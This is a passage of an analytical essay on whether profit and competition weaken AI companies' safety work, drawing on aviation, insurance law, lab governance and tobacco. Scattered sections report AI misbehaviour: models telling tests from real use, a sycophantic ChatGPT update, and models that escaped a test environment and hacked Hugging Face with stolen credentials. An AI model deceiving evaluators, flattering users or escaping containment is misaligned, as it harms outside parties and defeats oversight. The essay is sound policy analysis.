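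A proponent could instead assume that companies think the danger is small. Companies would then race even if they trusted each other completely, and a small yearly risk could add up to a large one. That argument depends on the risk staying above zero for decades and on companies never changing course as they learn more. Even then, the disaster in these models destroys the competitors but does not necessarily kill everybody.

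In Tan's model, companies can deploy a system even when their combined expected losses exceed their combined expected gains. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that can see each other still race if the hazard is low. They would race in fewer cases if they also counted everyone else's losses. Firms that keep their pace exactly at the threshold avoid the danger altogether, but they do so only when the hazard is high enough to make it in their interest.

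## When does the market pay for safety?

Customers pay for safety in most products, even if it also slows a company down, as the models of racing assume. A bank won't use a chatbot that invents interest rates, and a programmer will drop an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. A company whose AI models misbehave loses sales, so it has a reason to fix them even if it cares only about profit.

The origins of ChatGPT support this argument. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training with human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The much smaller model was more useful because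 of a technique from safety research, which OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT.

The argument that the market pays for safety is weaker when the person at risk is not the customer. A model that follows its user's instructions is a better product, but it may also follow the instructions of a user who wants to make a pathogen.

### One provider and several clients

Companies that use AI can also lose money when it makes mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of error in a market where one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms use it to serve their customers. The firms lose reputation or pay fines for accidents such as bad advice or toxic replies. Both the provider and the firms can reduce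 accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b ÷ N^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *N* is the effective amount of safety data. β measures how quickly the cost of accidents falls as data increases. If β is 1, doubling the data halves that cost.

Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer moves from one firm to another. If β is 1 and six firms sell products with a similarity of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, then by Tsoy's formulas each firm ends up with twice as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

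More competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that fund safety. With the same numbers, each firm in a market of six has about 24 per cent less safety data than each firm in a market of two.

The provider may invest too little in safety. In the main version of the model, it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model, and the firms keep part of that benefit. If the provider charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, it may collect only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This assumes that the data's benefit to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they make up the difference, so the shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it.

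A travel agency can make up for a chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice, which is Tsoy's example, but it could not make up for a provider that lost control of a model during training. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less common with more data. The paper is also purely theoretical. It gives a good reason to expect companies to reduce everyday mistakes, but does not cover whether they would prevent a disaster.

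### Why flying became safe

Aviation is probably the best example of a commercial industry that became very safe. MIT News' *Study* reports an estimate by MIT's Arnold Barnett that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16.

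Airlines have commercial reasons to avoid crashes, but passengers do little to reward them for being safer than their rivals. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that travellers can compare fares and legroom but can't see the chance of a crash, so an airline that spent more on safety would struggle to charge more for it. Most airlines therefore don't advertise their safety, and similar airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records.

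Passengers react to crashes, but not for long. One study reviewed by Savage found that American airlines lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of a month's traffic after a crash. In Taiwan, an airline's traffic fell by about 22 per cent for two and a half months. Savage thinks passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline, which may be enough to stop a race to the bottom.

Barnett attributes the long improvement in airline safety to better technology, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Large differences between countries also suggest that commercial incentives are not enough. In 2018–22, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records as in the safest group. Airlines need to earn money in both groups, but regulation, infrastructure and wealth differ.

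### Are profitable airlines safer?

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the earlier margin made it less likely that an accident had caused the low profit. Rose also controlled for the year, flight length and other conditions.

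Airlines with profit margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so she could largely rule out managers who are good at both profit and safety as the explanation. Smaller airlines showed the relationship most clearly, and she found no clear effect for the largest.

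Later studies are less consistent. According to Savage's review, Raghavan and Rhoades found much the same pattern as Rose among 30 American airlines between 1980 and 2002. Dionne and colleagues studied 120 Canadian airlines and found that smaller ones with higher margins had more accidents. But smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and those with debts greater than their assets had worse safety records.

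A study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, described by BYU News, found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. Every 10 per cent deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. Managers may be most tempted to save money on safety when they can almost reach a target.

Financial weakness can also make managers more cautious. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, after an accident that destroyed an aircraft, less profitable airlines with good safety records increased their sales of aircraft by 55 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for more profitable airlines with similarly good records. The researchers think the less profitable airlines feared that another accident would put them out of business.

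These studies compare airlines that made different amounts of money, but nearly all of the airlines wanted to make more, so the studies don't test whether pursuing profit makes flying safer. Rose's result suggests that an airline with money to spare can afford more safety. It also suggests that financial pressure makes flying more dangerous, which is closer to what critics of the profit motive would expect.

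### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company can cause an accident even when it has a great deal to lose from one. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but the software relied on only one.

Democratic staff of a congressional committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for 18 months. They found that competition with Airbus led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Managers installed countdown clocks to remind workers of deadlines, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), and the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor.

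The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also failed. Its managers overruled their own experts when Boeing asked them to, and some of the people checking the aircraft on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees. The case is evidence that commercial pressure can undermine safety and that regulators don't always correct the problem.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a near miss the day before the first crash, when MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know about them.

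Boeing estimated in early 2020 that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. It therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes, but its senior managers could not act on that reason because they had failed to understand the danger.

The legal penalty was much smaller. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The judge wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Claims Journal, 2025), but said he had no authority to reject it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge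 in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

### The evidence on AI

Nobody has a comparable safety record for AI. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, concluded that competitive pressure may lead companies to give risk management lower priority. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

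Encouragingly, the 2026 edition reports that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Most of these measures were voluntary, but the market did not necessarily produce them, because the companies might have been worried about future laws or the danger itself rather than about customers.

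Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. If developers can miss dangerous behaviour for this reason, customers have even less chance of noticing it, whereas airline passengers can find out which airlines have had crashes.

### When a company cannot pay

Even an airline whose passengers ignored safety would have a reason to prevent crashes, because it would have to pay for the damage. In Savage's model, such an airline keeps spending on prevention until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected crash costs. This reasoning fails if the company doesn't have enough money to pay for the damage.

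A company has less financial reason to prevent damage that it could not fully pay for. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage. It could spend $50 million to reduce the chance to 1 per cent. That would save other people $200 million in expected damage, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss would fall by just $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend the money. Even without limited liability, the problem would remain whenever the damage exceeded everything the owners had.

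The company also has little reason to buy full insurance. Insurance sold at cost would be $400 million, while the company's expected loss if uninsured is only $20 million. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check the company's precautions, spending $50 million on safety makes sense, because reducing the risk lowers the premium from $400 million to $200 million. If the insurer can't check, it can't offer the company a lower premium for being careful.

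For AI, this depends on whether insurers will sell the cover, and many have become more cautious. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One worry is that thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could lead all of them to claim at once.

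Insurers have been more willing to cover small losses they can measure. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when a chatbot performs much worse than expected. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. That would pay for many ordinary claims, but only 1.5 per cent of the damage in the $20 billion example.

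### Making near misses expensive

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the problem. Courts normally award punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Weil would also let courts award them when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe happened.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that society values at $100 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million. If the system also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a near miss, a penalty of $10 billion for each near miss would make the company expect to pay the full $100 million:

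$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

A very large AI company could pay that. But if near misses were a thousand times rarer, the penalty would have to be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The proposal therefore works only for catastrophes whose smaller versions are likely to be much more common. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses. Tan's collateral idea avoids waiting for an accident, but somebody would still have to decide which systems were safe enough to deploy.

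### Which dangers customers can help prevent

Markets reward safety most reliably when harm is frequent, visible, traceable and survivable. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice usually meets all four conditions. Air crashes are too rare for passengers to judge most airlines by them, but they are visible, investigators can often trace their causes, and the industry survives to make changes. If a chatbot helped somebody start a pandemic, investigators might never connect the outbreak to the chatbot's developer. Customers also couldn't respond to an AI system that killed everyone by choosing a safer one, because none of them would be alive.

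Commercial safety work could still reduce the risk of such a catastrophe if small and large failures have the same causes. Customers already want agents that follow instructions, and an agent that ignores instructions might be an early version of one that escapes control. Fixing that problem for customers would then protect everyone else too. But if a more capable model behaved well only while people were watching, customers could be satisfied with it and the danger would remain.

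## What has commercial pressure done inside AI companies?

OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $30 billion would last about eight months.

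Anthropic depends less on new money. It had two profitable quarters in a row before its share sale. It raised $124 million in its first major funding round in 2021, and investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending even more. Together they plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's figures from October 2026. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years. It argues that labs must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on such sums, and that a company preparing to sell shares has to keep offering better models to justify its price.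 This is a reasonable inference from the size of the investment, but it doesn't show that anyone has made a product less safe because of this pressure.

### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

Outside shareholders have little formal power over either company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and capped investors' returns when it first accepted their money in 2019. In October 2025 it removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. OpenAI also agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

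Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of its IPO filing, most of the board is elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. This protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but it doesn't protect the public if the founders themselves want to go fast. Under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

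Commercial pressure can also override formal control. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all of the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to move to Microsoft. He was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff and its main source of funding.

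### Less time for testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch that May, and that staff were invited to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that some testers now had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. These people blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

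It seems well established that testing became shorter. It is less clear whether it also became worse, because an automated test can cover more in a day than people can in a week. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour and might therefore miss dangerous capabilities in future systems.

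The evidence that competition was the reason is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, allege that Altman moved the launch up to beat Google and cut months of planned testing to a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The claim about the launch date is unproven, but unlike most claims about motive, it could be checked against internal messages.

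The New York Times made a more serious accusation in September 2026. According to Basu, it reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, they ignored specific warnings, which is worse than running short of time. It is still unclear whether they did it for money.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

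Several companies take their competitors' behaviour into account in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind similarly states in its framework that its safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

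Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy still allows a delay, mainly when Anthropic is in the lead and its managers think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

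These policies are better evidence than anonymous complaints because the companies published them. They follow the same reasoning as Grace's imaginary developer, who deploys a dangerous model because somebody else would deploy it anyway. That reasoning doesn't require a profit motive, since a charity might write the same exception if it believed careless rivals would overtake it. Investors matter more if they are the reason the rivals won't stop, or if a company invokes the exception when stopping would have reduced the risk.

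### Staff who left

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity when he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause on leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". That same month, current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in video testimonies for a campaign that the labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution,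 according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These people are probably sincere, but they are not a random sample, because employees who were satisfied with safety had less reason to resign or make a video. Leike moved to Anthropic, so his resignation was a judgement on one company, not on commercial AI as a whole.

OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to win before any investor could profit from it, which complicates the case against investors. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Dario Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would avoid an arms race and eventually work with an international body. He recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how OpenAI, then still a nonprofit without shareholders, could raise more money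 and win.

### An update that flattered users

The clearest case of an AI company putting a commercial measure ahead of a warning is OpenAI's update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version of GPT-4o praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and then published an unusually detailed explanation.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the company concluded that this new signal had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the test results and user feedback. It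 later called this the wrong decision.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. It also reported that in October 2025, months after the withdrawal, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and set a target of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it wants people to come back because the product is useful, and that it doesn't try to maximise the time they spend on it.

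Engagement only partly explains the flattery. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2023 that several companies' models flattered users, and that people judging answers sometimes preferred a convincing flattering answer to a correct one. A nonprofit that trained its model on the same judgements would run into the same problem. The commercial measure seems to have made the update look like a success despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI could reverse the update within days because users noticed the flattery and complained, but they would have had more trouble noticing a model that hid its behaviour.

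### Restraint that cost money

Companies have also accepted losses for caution. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic lost the chance to be first and the race started anyway, roughly as the theory predicts when only one company holds back.

The costs of more recent restrictions are clearer. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. An early version of its filters to stop Claude from helping people make weapons raised the computing needed to answer a question by 23.7 per cent. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons,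 risking a contract worth up to $200 million. That was about 1.4 per cent of its annualised revenue, though President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks such choices spread through the industry in a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly improve safety this way, but the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he runs Anthropic.

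OpenAI has made sacrifices too. It said in September 2026 that it had held back a more powerful model, and Altman put off its public share sale. He told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). But OpenAI is losing $10.9 billion a quarter, so it might have had other reasons to avoid the scrutiny of a public sale, and it kept raising money privately.

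Except for the delay of Claude in 2022 and perhaps the model that OpenAI held back, these decisions limited who could use AI or what they could do with it, but did little to slow the development of more capable systems.

### The call to slow down

A security failure in July 2026 drew public attention to the speed of AI development. During an internal test, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same month, 1,224 employees of leading labs signed an open letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

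Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on companies to slow the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

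Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct.

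Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute, even though he gains from Anthropic moving fast. But the only step Anthropic took immediately concerns inspection, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that September as they competed for customers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerated how much they needed each other's agreement.

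David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who opposes a slowdown, made nearly the same demand as Irving. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were seeking regulation for their own benefit. In November Amodei proposed that a law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

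### The White House Accord

Trump did not want a slowdown. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" two days after Amodei's essay. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

The Accord asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists as follows:

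1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

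The companies also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. The fourth layer is probably the most useful addition for countering commercial pressure, because it lets people who find a danger report it to the board without going through the managers responsible for the launch. It might have helped the OpenAI staff whose warnings executives reportedly ignored.

However, the Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord does not limit the speed of AI development or, as Gan points out, require companies to publish their audit results, so a customer or investor may never learn that a company failed an audit. The auditors may not be fully independent either. Mills says some evaluators are distrusted because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. The Accord's text acknowledges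 that Congress might later turn the four layers into law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

### Would slowing down together be illegal?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Paying customers have an interest in better products, and American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back improvements.

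The subscribers have to show an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, since each may have its own reasons. Altman, Musk and Hassabis praised Amodei's essay on the day he published it, but that does not mean the four had agreed to do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models, which makes it hard to say what customers lost.

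A real agreement to slow down would be legally riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Shared safety standards are easier to defend. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying joint work on standards against its harm to competition.

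Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The law leaves companies free to slow down separately, which each has a commercial reason to avoid, but makes it legally risky for them to slow down together. This gives some support to the claim that market rules can prolong a race that the competitors say they would like to end, though it also gives them a convenient excuse for continuing.

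### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies don't believe in the danger, or exaggerate it for profit. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* in Byline Times, argues that the companies use unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. Warning that a product could take over the world makes it sound capable of running an office. A trillion-dollar company could also afford an expensive safety regime more easily than a new company could.

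Alexander rejects all of this. He first points out that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, mostly academics, and more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company and is not worried.

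Alexander's second argument is that the warnings predate the companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to deal with the risk of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he worried about how to get rival organisations to cooperate. He did not found Anthropic until 2021, so he is very unlikely to have been advertising it.

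Alexander also thinks that such a plot would be foolish. Events in September partly support him. After the companies' warnings, the president attacked them, customers sued them, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. But Anthropic's shares sold very well two months later. Fear may help a company with some customers and investors while harming it politically.

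His evidence makes it very unlikely that the leaders invented their fears to sell chatbots. It is less effective against the charge about regulation, because a sincere person can support a rule that also benefits their company. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally when the shops were closed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He still objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow everyone down. If all the companies slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would stay in front.

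We can best test the charge about regulation by looking at who would have to comply. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most small rivals are exempt from them. The effect of federal testing is less clear. Some makers of open models told Fortune (2026) in August that they didn't know whether they could submit their models, and feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed ones. So a rule could protect the large companies even if nobody intended it to.

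### Does outside money make a lab less safe?

If dependence on investors made companies careless, one might expect those that need outside money to have the worst safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. These were the grades in December 2025:

| Company | Main source of money | Grade |
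|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's profits | C |
| xAI | Outside investors | D |
| Z.ai | Outside investors | D |
| Meta | Its own profits | D |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company's profits | D− |

The two companies with the highest grades relied heavily on investors, but so did two that got a D. Eight companies are too few to separate the effect of funding from the effects of country, age or the founders' beliefs. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI largely over safety. The grades also depend on what companies disclose, and a company that needs to attract investors and staff may publish more. Still, the table doesn't support the simple idea that outside capital makes a lab less careful. Companies that fund AI from their own profits also want to beat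 their rivals.

### Profit, haste, error and rivalry between states

Many of these cases have more than one plausible cause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. Managers in less of a hurry might have noticed, but a government laboratory or a university could also have overlooked a fault in a complicated new system.

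Rivalry between countries, like profit, discourages AI companies from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists both the money invested in AI and the fear of losing the lead to China as obstacles to a slowdown. Alex Zhao, a scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. Amodei would not slow down by more than America's lead over China.

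No study seems to have separated these causes. A researcher could try by recording, for each model release, how many days the safety team had for testing, whether a rival was about to launch, and whether the company was raising money. If testing became shorter before a rival's launch but not before other deadlines, competition would be the more likely reason. If it became shorter during fundraising when no rival was close to launching, that would suggest pressure from investors. But companies rarely publish how long their tests last, and some rivals create more than one kind of pressure. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, it threatened both OpenAI's sales and America's lead. Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but it is unclear from his remark which threat made him hurry.

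## What harm have other profitable industries done?

AI companies are young, and outsiders have seen few of their internal messages. Older industries left a fuller record, partly because lawsuits forced them to hand over their files. Several kept selling products for decades after scientists, sometimes their own, warned of the danger.

### Tobacco

In 1950 researchers published the first solid evidence that smoking was harmful, and the tobacco industry began trying to discredit it almost at once, as *Social Studies of Science and denialism* recounts. The industry set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and the Tobacco Institute, which *Harmful Marketing* describes as organisations for casting doubt on the research. In a private memo in 1963, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads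 of seven tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The companies also used voluntary promises to avoid legislation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a major British-based company, showing that the industry knew its voluntary marketing codes did not work. The codes still gave companies credibility and access to governments.

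The American government sued the tobacco industry in 1999. In 2006 a judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first television and newspaper advertisements until November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. By then, taxes, advertising limits and smoking bans had probably done more than the lawsuit to reduce smoking. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022.

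The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and still kills more than 7 million a year. Not all of these deaths can be attributed to the industry's deception, because some people would have smoked anyway and state-owned companies sell cigarettes too.

### Leaded petrol

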